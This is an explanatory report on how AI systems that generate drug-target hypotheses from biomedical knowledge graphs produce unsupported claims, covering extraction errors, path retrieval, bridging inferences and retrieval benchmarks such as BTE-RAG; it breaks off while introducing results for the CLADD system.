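# Checking AI explanations of drug-target hypotheses against the literature

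## What do these systems produce, and when is an explanation unsupported?

Most drugs work by attaching to a molecule in the body, usually a protein, and changing what it does. That molecule is the drug's target. A hypothesis in early drug discovery typically links a disease, a gene or protein that contributes to it, and a drug that might act on that protein. Some AI systems now help produce and justify such hypotheses. They search a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of drugs, genes, diseases and the recorded relations between them, along with the papers behind it. A large language model then writes a mechanistic explanation, a step-by-step account of how acting on the target would change the disease. Such an explanation can read well and cite real papers but still include steps that no paper supports.

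### Choosing a target

A new drug typically takes about a decade and roughly $2 billion to reach the market, according to figures cited in *RAGPPI* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2026). Researchers choose the target near the start of that decade, and a bad choice can use up much of the money before anyone finds out. *Biomedical knowledge graphs driving new target identification and novel drug discovery* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many failed programs to target hypotheses that entered expensive laboratory and clinical stages without enough genetic, mechanistic or safety evidence.

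Before building a system to help drug discovery researchers, Li, Chen and Jeon (2025), in *GraPPI*, interviewed five of them about how they choose drug targets by hand. The interviews took place in February 2024 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The researchers start from an initial protein with a known link to a disease. They enter it into STRING, a public database of protein interactions, and get back a graph of several hundred proteins. Then they search Google for each candidate's effect on the initial protein and discard those without the effect they want. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, the initial protein might be MAPT, which promotes the disease when it carries too many phosphate groups. The researcher then looks in the graph for proteins that add phosphate to MAPT.

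The five wanted a language model to give them a chain of interactions linking the initial protein to the proposed target, drawn from data they already trusted, with reasons they could fact-check. Five people is a small sample, and two of them collaborated with the research team, so the study is better evidence of how the work is done than of what the field thinks. Jeon's group, which interviewed five researchers with the same experience (quite possibly the same five), adds that a useful answer states which proteins interact, what the interaction does, and what that means for treatment. In their example, Keap1 normally causes the cell to break down Nrf2. Certain protective compounds block that breakdown, so Nrf2 accumulates and switches on genes that help guard against cancer. Each of these statements is an atomic claim because a reader can check it separately.

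### Links, paths and one worked mechanism

A knowledge graph is a directed, labeled graph. In *Bridging data and discovery*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write it as G = (V, E), where V is the set of entities and E is the set of relations between them. A single relation, such as "drug X inhibits protein Y", is a link. A chain of links that connects two entities through others is a path. Many graphs also store a link's provenance, which is the database or paper it came from.

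DrugMechDB is a hand-built graph of this kind that researchers often use as an answer key for mechanisms. *DrugMechDB* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues, 2023) describes 5,666 paths covering 4,583 indications, each of which pairs a drug with a disease it treats. The curators worked mainly from summaries of each drug in two reference databases, DrugBank and Inxight Drugs. They deliberately left out primary papers with experimental results, and they cut or merged steps to keep the paths short, so a path is an edited summary of other summaries. Only 2,924 of the graph's 10,184 distinct associations (about 29%) also appear in MechRepoNet, a larger graph that combines 18 sources.

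Su Lab's *Path ID* page for imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia, shows one complete path. Imatinib decreases the activity of BCR-ABL, an abnormal fusion protein. BCR-ABL increases a kinase activity, in which an enzyme attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. That activity is associated with signaling through a protein called Rho. Rho signaling is associated with more cell proliferation and less apoptosis (programmed cell death), and both changes are associated with the leukemia.

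### From a question to a written explanation

Together, two published systems cover the steps needed to turn a question about imatinib into a written explanation. Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, built BTE-RAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a language model retrieved text or graph data to base its answer on. Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval*, built HGCR, which also retrieves abstracts and prompts a language model for a full explanation.

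Joy and Su used a fixed template to turn DrugMechDB paths into test questions. For imatinib, the question would be which gene plays the largest mechanistic role in how the drug treats chronic myeloid leukemia.

*Entity matching.* Software maps the names in the question to identifiers in the graph. This can be difficult because a user's wording may differ from the recorded name. The disease in the DrugMechDB record, for example, is "Chronic phase chronic myeloid leukemia", which is narrower than what most users would type. *KGML-xDTD*, which describes a system that predicts drug treatments, looked for DrugMechDB's mechanisms among the three-link paths in its own graph and found a match for only 472 of 3,327 drug–disease pairs. It attributes the loss partly to imperfect entity matching and partly to gaps in the graph.

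*Path retrieval.* BTE-RAG queries a federation of 61 biomedical databases. For a gene question, it searches once for genes linked to the drug and once for genes linked to the disease, then turns each link into a short sentence. If a gene appears in both lists, the language model has to notice it and connect the drug to the disease through it. HGCR retrieves whole paths by finding the shortest chains between two concepts and ranking them with a trained model. Its links are much weaker than DrugMechDB's, because HGCR links two concepts if both appear in the same abstract in MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical papers, even in different sentences. These links don't show how the concepts are related or whether the paper reported a relation.

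For each link on the chosen path, HGCR collects the abstracts that mention both concepts and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the pair.

To write the explanation, the model receives the abstracts and an instruction to describe how an indirect relationship "might exist" and to connect the material into "a coherent narrative". For imatinib, a good explanation would be roughly that the drug blocks BCR-ABL, growth signals fall, the leukemic cells stop multiplying and die, and the disease recedes.

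### Support and truth

A claim is supported if the cited or retrieved source states or entails it. It is unsupported if the source does neither, and contradicted if the source denies it. All three labels describe how the claim relates to the source, not whether the claim is true.

Imatinib illustrates the difference between an explanation being true and being supported by the retrieved passage. Suppose the passage is two sentences from the imatinib entry in Inxight Drugs, which NCATS, a US government research center, maintains. The first describes imatinib as an inhibitor of the BCR-ABL tyrosine kinase, the abnormal enzyme that causes chronic myeloid leukemia. The second reports that the drug inhibits proliferation and induces apoptosis in BCR-ABL-positive cell lines and in fresh leukemic cells. The table compares the DrugMechDB path with that passage.

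| Link in the path | Relevant content of the passage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Imatinib decreases BCR-ABL activity | Imatinib inhibits BCR-ABL | Supported |
| BCR-ABL increases serine/threonine kinase activity | BCR-ABL is a tyrosine kinase | Unsupported |
| That kinase activity goes with Rho signaling | None | Unsupported |
| Rho signaling goes with more proliferation and less apoptosis | Imatinib has the opposite effects on leukemic cells; no mention of Rho | Unsupported |
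| More proliferation and less apoptosis go with the leukemia | The drug's effects on cells from patients | Arguable |

Only the first link is clearly supported, although this mechanism is about as well established as any drug's. DrugBank's *Imatinib* entry quotes an oncologist's report of complete blood responses in 53 of 54 patients taking 300 mg or more a day. These two sentences don't support the middle of the path, but it may well be correct too, and a wider search might find papers that support it.

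The DrugMechDB link in the second row should be labeled "unsupported" rather than "contradicted". Tyrosine kinases and serine/threonine kinases attach phosphate to different amino acids, and PubChem (2005), another public database, also describes imatinib as a tyrosine kinase inhibitor. But an enzyme can have more than one activity, so calling BCR-ABL a tyrosine kinase does not rule out a second activity. If an explanation cites DrugMechDB itself for a sentence stating this link, the sentence becomes supported, even though the biology has not changed. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues are confident in the database overall but tell users to assess individual records critically, partly because the curators may have made errors.

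A true claim can also be missing from a source that experts trust. The researchers whom Li and colleagues interviewed expressed full confidence in STRING. During the later case study, one expert pointed out that the protein TUBB3 interacts with MAPT through phosphorylation. STRING had no record of this interaction, so the expert's claim would be unsupported if checked against STRING alone.

"Hallucination", the usual word for model errors, can mean either a false statement or an unsupported one. Joy and Su define hallucinations as fluent outputs that are factually incorrect. Li and colleagues use the word for text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which is mostly a test of support. A correct statement about Rho signaling that appears in none of the retrieved abstracts is a hallucination under Li and colleagues' definition but not under Joy and Su's. Two studies could therefore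 count errors in the same explanation and get quite different totals, each correct under its own definition.

A claim can agree with every abstract in the prompt and still conflict with a paper that nobody retrieved. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists the hidden refutation of a hypothesis among the things that can go unnoticed in published work.

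### Four ways an explanation goes wrong

The crudest failure is citing a publication that does not exist, which anyone can catch by looking it up. A system like HGCR has some protection because the links in its graph include the index numbers of real abstracts, but a model that writes citations from parametric memory (what it learned in training rather than what it was given to read) has no such protection.

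It takes more work to catch a citation to a real paper that does not contain the claim. One of HGCR's sample explanations concerns isavuconazole, an antifungal, and sunitinib, a cancer drug. The explanation used a retrieved study of three other antifungals as evidence that strong inhibitors of CYP3A, the enzyme that breaks down sunitinib, can raise exposure to sunitinib. Citing that study for the sentence "isavuconazole raises sunitinib levels" would be an error of this kind, because the study covers the right topic and enzyme but the wrong antifungals. A reader who checked only that the paper existed, or skimmed the title, could easily miss the error. HGCR's explanation did not make this mistake. It described the effect as a possibility and included a caveat that the abstracts did not directly discuss an interaction between the two drugs.

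An explanation can also include a link with no source. In another HGCR sample, on the antidepressant bupropion and the gene SLC6A3, the explanation cites one abstract for the role of dopamine in cognition and another for a case of psoriasis. It cites none for the step on which the whole mechanism depends, that bupropion blocks the dopamine transporter, which SLC6A3 encodes. The step is standard pharmacology, and the expert who reviewed the explanation accepted it. But a reader cannot tell from the text whether the step came from an abstract or from the model's training, and with a less well-known drug that would matter a good deal. Curated data can have a milder version of this problem. DrugMechDB attaches references to a record as a whole, so the seven relationships in the imatinib record share one reference field, and a user who doubts the Rho link has to work out which source, if any,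 it came from.

The failure most particular to hypothesis generation is a bridging inference presented as a finding. A bridging inference joins separately supported links into a conclusion that none of the sources contains. HGCR's explanation for icariin, a plant compound, and vascular dementia is built on one. It draws on three bodies of work:

- icariin protects dopamine-producing neurons, in research on Parkinson's disease;
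- damage to a dopamine pathway contributes to apathy, in studies of primates;
- apathy predicts social withdrawal, in a study of patients with vascular dementia.

The model joined these into a chain from icariin, through dopamine and apathy, to a possible improvement in vascular dementia. The step from dopamine to apathy is weak because the patient study, as the explanation describes it, linked apathy to withdrawal but not to dopamine. Apathy in vascular dementia could have another cause, in which case protecting dopamine neurons might do little for it.

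The explanation included the caveats that there is no direct evidence of icariin's effects on vascular dementia and that the relationship is hypothetical. Rewritten without them as "icariin reduces apathy in vascular dementia by protecting dopamine neurons", it would present a bridging inference as a finding. The sentence could carry three genuine citations, each accurate for one link in the inference, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

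### Why a good hypothesis has to go beyond its sources

Ruling out bridging inferences altogether would also rule out new hypotheses. A hypothesis is new only if no paper already states that the drug should help with the disease, and in that case the system must have supplied at least one step itself.

Researchers were taking such steps from the literature long before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published facts but that nobody has drawn, because the facts sit in separate specialties whose members don't read one another. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the pattern in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. One literature connects A to B, another connects B to C, and nobody has published a connection between A and C. In Swanson's first example, A was dietary fish oil and C was Raynaud's disease,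 in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes go into spasm, typically in the cold. One of the B terms was blood viscosity. Fish oil can lower it, and doctors had reported abnormally high viscosity in Raynaud patients, so fish oil might help them.

The first premise of that argument is about what fish oil does, while the second is about what doctors had seen in patients. High viscosity might accompany Raynaud's disease without causing the symptoms, so the conclusion could have been false even if both premises were true. Testing it required a trial, and *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) reports one. Researchers at Albany Medical College gave fish oil to Raynaud patients in a controlled trial with 32 participants and concluded that it "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The result is encouraging, but the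 trial was small and its conclusion was tentative.

Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that they brought two literatures together to draw attention to a connection from A to C that might be worth investigating, not to "prove" it. Reviewing their work in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Bekhuis (2006) likewise notes that the hypotheses still need independent experimental tests.

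Researchers applied the method to graphs well before the current systems existed. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) recovered the fish oil hypothesis semi-automatically, using relations that software had extracted from papers. Language models have added prose, which makes the inference harder to see. Swanson and Smalheiser's software, ARROWSMITH, showed users article titles with words in common, so users made the inference themselves and knew they had. A generated explanation already contains the inference, worded as confidently as the established facts around it.

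So it is fair to require that an explanation support every link and label every inference as such, but not that it give a source for every sentence. The icariin explanation labels its inferences well but lacks support for dopamine as the cause of apathy in vascular dementia. A sentence stating as established fact that icariin treats the disease would fail this standard even if a later trial proved it right.

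An explanation can correctly label its speculation without making the hypothesis worth an experiment. Another HGCR explanation links the gene SEZ6L2 to calcitriol, the active form of vitamin D. It states that the abstracts contain no direct evidence of an interaction, and it suggests that the two may share signaling pathways in neural development and in glioma, a type of brain tumor. But it leaves the specific molecular mechanism to further research, so a laboratory would have to propose one before it had much to test.

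## How does a plausible but unsupported mechanism arise?

Errors can enter an explanation before a language model starts writing, when software extracts links from papers, matches names or chooses a path. The model can then add its own mistakes.

### What a link leaves out

HGCR's links record only that two concepts share an abstract, so they can hide a negative result. Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020), in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, discuss a sentence reporting that overnight exposure to 1 micromolar safrole, a plant compound, did not alter cell proliferation. A co-occurrence graph would link safrole to cell proliferation based on that sentence, just as it would if safrole had increased proliferation. Counting abstracts doesn't solve the problem. MRI and stroke appear together in many papers because doctors use MRI to diagnose strokes, not because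 either affects the other. HGCR does give the model the abstracts as well as the path, so the model could detect a negative result, which it couldn't do if it received only the link.

Other graphs record the type of relation, often extracted automatically from text. SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, applies hand-written rules to one sentence at a time and produces triples such as "aspirin TREATS headache". By June 2019, SemMedDB, a public database of SemRep's output, held about 98 million triples from more than 29 million abstracts. A triple contains more information than a co-occurrence but still omits much of what the sentence reported. The examples below are from Kilicoglu and colleagues, slightly simplified.

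| The text | The triple | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight exposure to 1 micromolar safrole did not alter cell proliferation | Safrole does not affect cell proliferation | Dose and duration |
| The contribution of stem cells to kidney repair | Stem cells affect wound healing | The organ, and whether the effect is good or bad |
| Tumor formation mediated by ErbB2 | The ERBB2 gene affects tumor formation | Whether the gene promotes tumors or prevents them |
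| Kidney infections in cattle commonly result from infections lower in the urinary tract | Urinary tract infection causes kidney infection | The species |

All four triples are fair summaries of the text. Problems arise when a path applies one of them to a different setting. SemRep records the species (cattle) in a separate triple, so a path that uses only the causal triple omits it. Someone reading "safrole does not affect cell proliferation" could easily conclude that it has no effect at any dose.

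SemRep's index of gene names covers only human genes and does not distinguish a gene from the protein it encodes. SemRep can therefore record a finding about a mouse gene under the human gene of the same name. A drug that reduces a gene's expression can also look the same as one that blocks the protein, although the two effects require quite different molecules.

### How often extraction goes wrong

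Kilicoglu and colleagues, who include SemRep's developers, compared its output with 1,371 triples that annotators had marked by hand in 500 randomly chosen sentences. They measured precision, the share of extracted triples that are correct, and recall, the share of the annotators' triples that the program found. With exact matches required, precision was 0.55 and recall was 0.34. They considered exact matching too strict because some mismatches involved interchangeable concepts and others were the annotators' mistakes. When they allowed for both, precision rose to 0.69 and recall to 0.42.

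Even on the more generous count, about three in ten of the extracted relations were wrong. Each of those errors would enter a graph with a reference to a real abstract. A model that accurately repeats one of these relations and cites the abstract would then produce an unsupported claim with a genuine citation.

SemRep did much better on a standard benchmark of chemicals that cause diseases, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.24. But the scoring counted a triple as wrong only if both its entities matched ones the annotators had marked, so it left out many triples in which SemRep had misidentified an entity. It also accepted vague relations such as AFFECTS and ASSOCIATED_WITH as matches for a causal one. SemRep's precision was 0.59 on an earlier test of interactions between substances, which are probably closer to what a drug–target link records.

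Low recall is also a problem, even when the extracted relations are correct. A program that misses more than half of the relations stated in the sentences it reads will miss some of the negative and conflicting results. A path can then seem to have no evidence against it because the program never extracted that evidence as a link.

These figures are for the 2018 release of SemRep. Later work, such as *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*, has tried to make the program find more relations. A link supported by several abstracts is more likely to be right than one supported by a single extraction. If three extractions were each right with probability 0.69, and their errors were independent, at least one would be right with probability 1 − 0.31³, or about 0.97. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because fixed rules tend to produce the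 same mistake from the same wording.

### Wrong entities and crowded intersections

Matching names to entities caused 26.9% of SemRep's errors, more than any other source. SemRep relies on MetaMap for most of this matching. MetaMap is a program that maps phrases to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies. Kilicoglu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which MetaMap's F1 score (precision and recall combined into one number between 0 and 1) ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 depending on the test set.

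The UMLS lists "influenza" as a synonym for both the disease and the influenza vaccine. Without special handling, MetaMap can match the word "best" to an inherited eye disease and "favor" to a brand of supplement. SemRep's developers block such matches with a general rule and a list of 706 exceptions, but the list covers only the confusions that someone has noticed. Gene aliases are harder to handle. When several genes share an alias, SemRep returns all of them without selecting one.

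A mistake of this kind can do more damage in a graph than in a single sentence, because it merges two sets of neighbors. If software files papers about influenza under the vaccine, the graph will show the symptoms of the infection as effects of the vaccine. A path through the vaccine can then combine links from papers on two different subjects, and every link will have a real reference.

A path can also be misleading even when every entity in it is correct. Some concepts have so many neighbors that they connect almost any two other concepts. One with 10,000 neighbors provides a two-link path between nearly 50 million pairs. Likely examples are cell proliferation, inflammation, oxidative stress, and the signaling pathways that control growth and survival in many kinds of cell.

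One of HGCR's sample explanations proposes that GABA signaling and the balance of excitation in the brain connect the gene GABRA5 to carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. GABRA5 encodes part of a receptor for GABA, a chemical that quiets neurons. The expert who reviewed the explanation noted that carbamazepine works mainly by blocking sodium channels. The gene and the drug may well interact through the general excitability of neurons, but so might many other pairs of neuronal genes and epilepsy drugs, so a reader may learn little from such a connection.

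Tyagin and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the literature first connected in 2022 or later and found the shortest paths between them in the graph as it stood in 2021. They labeled a path positive if later abstracts about the pair also mentioned every concept on it. Although every pair had a verified connection, negative paths outnumbered positive ones by about 20 to 1, even after they capped the negatives at 200 per pair. The labels are rough, because a later abstract may leave out a step that matters or mention a concept that has nothing to do with the mechanism. Still, a path that connects the right two concepts is clearly weak evidence that the steps between them are right.

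The best versions of HGCR's ranking model reached an average precision of about 0.54 per query, where 1 would mean that every positive path ranked above every negative one. This is far better than chance, but many negative paths still rank near the top.

Searching for the shortest path may add another bias. A false link can act as a shortcut between two unrelated areas of biology, and a shortest-path search tends to find it. The links on a chosen path could therefore be wrong more often than links in the graph as a whole.

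### Joining the links

Suppose a path has four links, and each is supported with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, the probability that all four are supported is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If each link in a four-link explanation independently has a 90% chance of being supported, about a third of such explanations would contain at least one unsupported link, although a reader who spot-checked single links would find nine out of ten supported. For all four links to be supported 90% of the time, each would need a probability of about 0.974. If each link rested on one SemRep extraction, the probability that all four are supported would be only 0.23, even using the higher estimate of SemRep's precision, 0.69.

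Multiplying the links' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent, which is a simplification. If each link has a 0.9 chance of being correct, the true share of explanations without errors could be anywhere from 60%, if no explanation has more than one error, to 90%, if the errors all fall in the same explanations. The simple product is nearer the pessimistic end of that range.

The calculation also covers only the individual links, and a chain can fail even when every link is supported and true. For example, infusing dopamine into a vein raises the amount of dopamine in the body, and more dopamine in the brain eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Yet a dopamine infusion does not treat Parkinson's, because dopamine in the blood does not cross into the brain in useful amounts. Patients instead take levodopa, which does cross and which the brain converts into dopamine. Both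 links are correct, but the first concerns dopamine in the blood and the second concerns dopamine in the brain, so a graph with a single entry for dopamine would show an unbroken path from the infusion to symptom relief.

Sometimes a mechanism applies to two drugs, but the size of its effect differs between them. HGCR's evidence that isavuconazole might raise sunitinib levels came from strong inhibitors of CYP3A. One of them, ketoconazole, can double the amount of sunitinib in the blood, according to the expert reviewer. Isavuconazole is only a moderate inhibitor, so its effect could be much smaller, and the path through CYP3A cannot show whether the effect would matter to a patient. HGCR's explanation does describe the inhibition as moderate, but a graph that stored only "inhibits CYP3A" for both drugs would have lost that difference.

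The graph can also lose the sign of an effect. In the earlier example, blocking Keap1 raises Nrf2 because Keap1 lowers Nrf2. If the graph records only that a compound affects Keap1 and that Keap1 affects Nrf2, the path doesn't show whether Nrf2 goes up or down. The model then has to get the direction from the abstracts or from memory, or guess.

SemRep has 13 inference rules for combining triples, which it applies only within a sentence. From a phrase about joint replacement for adults with a hip fracture, it extracts "joint replacement treats adults" and "hip fractures occur in adults". One of the rules then combines these into "joint replacement treats hip fractures". This inference is safe because the phrase is about the same adults throughout. Applied across papers, the same rule would produce false claims. For example, it would infer "aspirin treats hip fractures" from "aspirin treats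 adults" and "hip fractures occur in adults".

An explanation that combines abstracts from different fields has no such protection. The papers may concern different patients, species, tissues or doses, and the writer seldom says which of these they assumed were the same.

### How the model fills the gaps

A prompt can presuppose that a relationship exists. HGCR's prompt asks how a relationship "might exist", which does not invite the reply that the abstracts support none. The model can still hedge, and HGCR's explanations often do, but it has been told to produce an explanation.

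Some of the sample explanations include findings that are not directly related to the target gene. One of the abstracts retrieved for bupropion and SLC6A3 described a patient whose psoriasis got worse on the drug. The model wrote that this was not directly related to the gene but still included it as an illustration of how complex such interactions are. It did the same in the carbamazepine explanation with a finding about a different gene, NTRK2, and childhood abuse. Neither passage is false, but both make the body of evidence look larger than it is.

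Tyagin and colleagues did not test the system on pairs of concepts with no known connection, so how often it would invent a mechanism for such pairs is unknown. Their automated tests used pairs that later research had connected, and experts proposed the five pairs in the case study. They generated explanations from both positive and negative paths, and those from higher-ranked paths tended to resemble the later literature more closely. But even the negative paths ran between concepts with a verified connection.

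If the abstracts lack a step that the explanation needs, the model can supply it from parametric memory. Tyagin and colleagues acknowledge that their models may do this, but they find some reassurance in a study called ClashEval, which found that models tend to follow the text they are given when it conflicts with what they learned in training. This is only partly reassuring, because abstracts that don't mention how a drug reaches its target can't conflict with what the model learned about that step.

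The information a model recalls may be correct, as it was for bupropion and the dopamine transporter. The greater danger is that the model lacks the information and guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this tendency, which the independent firm Artificial Analysis now runs on new models. The original version had 6,000 factual questions in six areas, including health and science. The test prompt states that admitting to not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows.

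The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, has an unusual denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers, so it describes what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. The most recent results vary widely between models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

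The guessing rate counts wrong guesses only among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's statements are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a guessing rate of 50%, and its published scores imply wrong answers on about 17% of all the questions.

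The rates also change quickly, sometimes for the worse. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures measures how often a model invents a step in a drug mechanism. The test covers many subjects besides biology, and it deliberately excludes retrieval, so the model answers without any papers or databases. Good abstracts could reduce guessing by supplying the missing fact. But some of the strongest models guess about half the time or more even after being told it is better not to, and a request for a coherent narrative seems unlikely to make them more careful.

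### The icariin explanation, claim by claim

HGCR's explanation for icariin and vascular dementia has several of these problems. It ends with a five-step chain in which icariin protects dopamine neurons, which alters dopamine pathways, which reduces apathy, which reduces social withdrawal, which may improve the symptoms of vascular dementia. Even if each step had a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all five were supported would be only 59%.

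The chain omits some of the claims in the prose. The table splits the whole explanation into atomic claims, lightly reworded, and lists the source each would need.

| Atomic claim | Type | Source needed |
|---|---|---|
| Icariin protects dopamine neurons | Link | An experiment that exposes such neurons to harm with and without icariin |
| Icariin alters two signaling pathways, PI3K/Akt and MEK/ERK | Link | An experiment that measures the activity of both |
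| These pathways are involved in cell survival | Link | A review or textbook |
| Dysfunction in a dopamine pathway contributes to apathy in primates | Link | The primate studies |
| Apathy is common in both Parkinson's disease and vascular dementia | Link | Surveys of patients with each disease |
| Apathy predicts social withdrawal in vascular dementia | Link | The patient study |
| There is no direct evidence of icariin's effects on vascular dementia | Statement about the literature | A documented search of the literature |
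| Icariin could promote dopamine signaling | Inference | An experiment that measures dopamine signaling after treatment |
| Icariin might reduce apathy in patients with vascular dementia | Bridging inference | A trial of icariin in these patients that measures apathy |
| Reducing apathy would reduce social withdrawal | Inference | A study that treats apathy and then measures withdrawal |
| Icariin could influence the development or progression of vascular dementia | Bridging inference | A long-term study of the course of the disease |

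The retrieved abstracts, according to the explanation, cover the claims about neurons, primates and social withdrawal. The explanation doesn't link the statement that apathy is common in both diseases to any particular study, so that statement could have come from an abstract or from the model's memory. A survey could settle whether the statement is true, but a reader would have to open the abstracts to find out whether they support it.

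The claim that there is no direct evidence also needs a source, even though it sounds modest. A handful of abstracts can show only that none of them comes from a paper on icariin and vascular dementia, not that no such paper exists. "The retrieved abstracts contain no direct evidence" would have been a supported claim, provided that the model had read them correctly.

Several of the inferences predict the effect of a treatment from an observation. The patient study found that apathy predicts social withdrawal, but treating apathy might not reduce withdrawal, because the severity of the dementia could cause both. The primate studies used animals with lesions from MPTP, a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. These studies suggest that losing dopamine neurons can cause apathy, but not that protecting them would relieve it.

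The last row of the table contains the largest leap, which is easy to miss because most of the explanation is about relieving a symptom. One sentence suggests that icariin could influence how vascular dementia develops or progresses. The dopamine argument doesn't support this, since a patient could become less apathetic while the damage to the blood vessels in the brain continued.

The most important premise is that a loss of dopamine signaling contributes to apathy in vascular dementia. It is not in the table because it is not stated in the explanation. The expert who reviewed the explanation supplied it, writing that this apathy "is understood to involve dysfunction in dopamine signaling", but gave no reference. The premise may be correct. Checking it would mean looking for studies that compare dopamine function in vascular dementia patients with and without apathy. Such studies would do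 more to show whether the hypothesis deserves an experiment than another paper on icariin and Parkinson's disease would.

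## Does retrieval from a knowledge graph reduce unsupported claims?

Retrieval from a knowledge graph clearly helped models name the right gene, but its effect on unsupported claims in written explanations is much less certain. In one test, the largest model had the lowest error rate with no retrieval. Retrieval ought to reduce unsupported claims because it gives a model facts that it would otherwise have to remember or guess. A direct test would have the same model write explanations with and without a graph, split them into atomic claims, and check each claim against the literature. The two most detailed comparisons used easier measures, such as whether the model named the right gene or whether another program rated its statements as plausible.

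### Naming the right gene

BTE-RAG draws on 61 databases, including DrugBank, the Gene Ontology (which records what genes do) and a database of how chemicals affect genes. The BioThings Explorer service queries them live and merges the results, so a newly recorded link can reach the model without anyone rebuilding the graph. Each link also includes the name of its source database.

The DrugMechDB questions that Joy and Su wrote fall into three sets, and each question has one entity as its answer:

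- 798 questions ask which gene plays the largest role in how a drug treats a disease.
- 201 ask which biochemical entity, such as a metabolite, the drug affects when it treats the disease.
- 842 name a disease and a biological process and ask for a drug that treats the disease by acting on that process.

Joy and Su put the questions to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, with and without the retrieved facts. A gene answer had to match the answer key exactly. Names of metabolites and drugs are less standardized, so Joy and Su graded those answers with software that scores how similar two phrases are in meaning. The table counts answers that scored at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

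| Questions | GPT-4o mini alone | GPT-4o mini with retrieval | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene (exact match) | 51.0% | 75.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| Metabolite (close match) | 13.9% | 25.4% | 14.9% | 26.4% |
| Drug (close match) | 13.1% | 13.7% | 15.3% | 17.1% |

The gene result is the most convincing because BTE-RAG also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56% to 80% on GeneTuring, a set of gene–disease questions that other researchers wrote.

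But retrieval also made some right answers wrong. On the 798 gene questions, it corrected 119 of GPT-4o's wrong answers but spoiled 49 right ones, about one in eleven of the answers GPT-4o had gotten right without retrieval. For GPT-4o mini, it corrected 245 and spoiled 47. Joy and Su found that retrieval hurt GPT-4o mini mainly because either the relevant entity was buried among many less specific ones or the graph lacked the necessary link.

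Retrieval made no reliable difference on the drug questions. The scoring may partly explain this. Several drugs often treat the same disease through the same process, but the answer key lists only one, so a model that named another valid drug could lose the point. Joy and Su acknowledge that allowing only one correct answer per question is a limitation.

The best amount of retrieved text also varied with the type of question. On the metabolite questions, Joy and Su kept most of the gain after discarding 90% of the retrieved sentences. On the drug questions, the small gain shrank when they dropped the least relevant 10–20% and essentially disappeared when they dropped more than 40%. A cutoff that works for one type of question may therefore fail for another.

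Database access alone does not guarantee improvement. Joy and Su also tested GeneGPT, in which the model writes its own queries to US government gene databases. On the mechanism questions, GPT-4o scored 42.7% or 44.0% with GeneGPT, depending on the version, compared with 69.8% without a database.

### Why known mechanisms are an easier test

In every BTE-RAG question, the drug treats the disease and curators have already worked out how. The databases that BioThings Explorer searches probably contain most of the answers too, since they include DrugBank, which was also one of the DrugMechDB curators' main sources. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can pick out a fact from retrieved text that came from the same source as the answer key.

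Retrieval helps less when the hypothesis is new. BCR-ABL appears among imatinib's targets and among the causes of chronic myeloid leukemia because researchers studied both for decades. If nobody has tried a drug against a disease, the two lists may share no genes, or they may share several heavily studied genes that are linked to many drugs and diseases. In either case, the model is still asked to name a gene. Joy and Su's three sets contain no drugs that fail to treat the disease, so the results don't show how often retrieval would lead a model to name a gene for a mechanism that doesn't exist.

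The test was also easier than real use because Joy and Su supplied the correct database identifiers for the drug and disease, which removed the entity-matching errors described earlier. They tested automatic matching separately, and it found every required entity in 89% to 99% of the questions, but those questions came from templates.

Most importantly, the models returned only answers because Joy and Su told them to leave out explanations. A model that correctly named BCR-ABL could still add an unsupported step about Rho signaling if asked to explain, and its accuracy score would not change.

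*RAG-Enhanced Collaborative LLM Agents for Drug Discovery* (Lee, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on less familiar cases. Its system, CLADD, predicts which proteins a molecule activates or inhibits. If the molecule is missing from the graph, CLADD finds the drug with the most similar structure and reasons from that drug's links. The researchers scored molecules in its databases separately from those outside them. The figures below are the share of the top five guesses that were correct.

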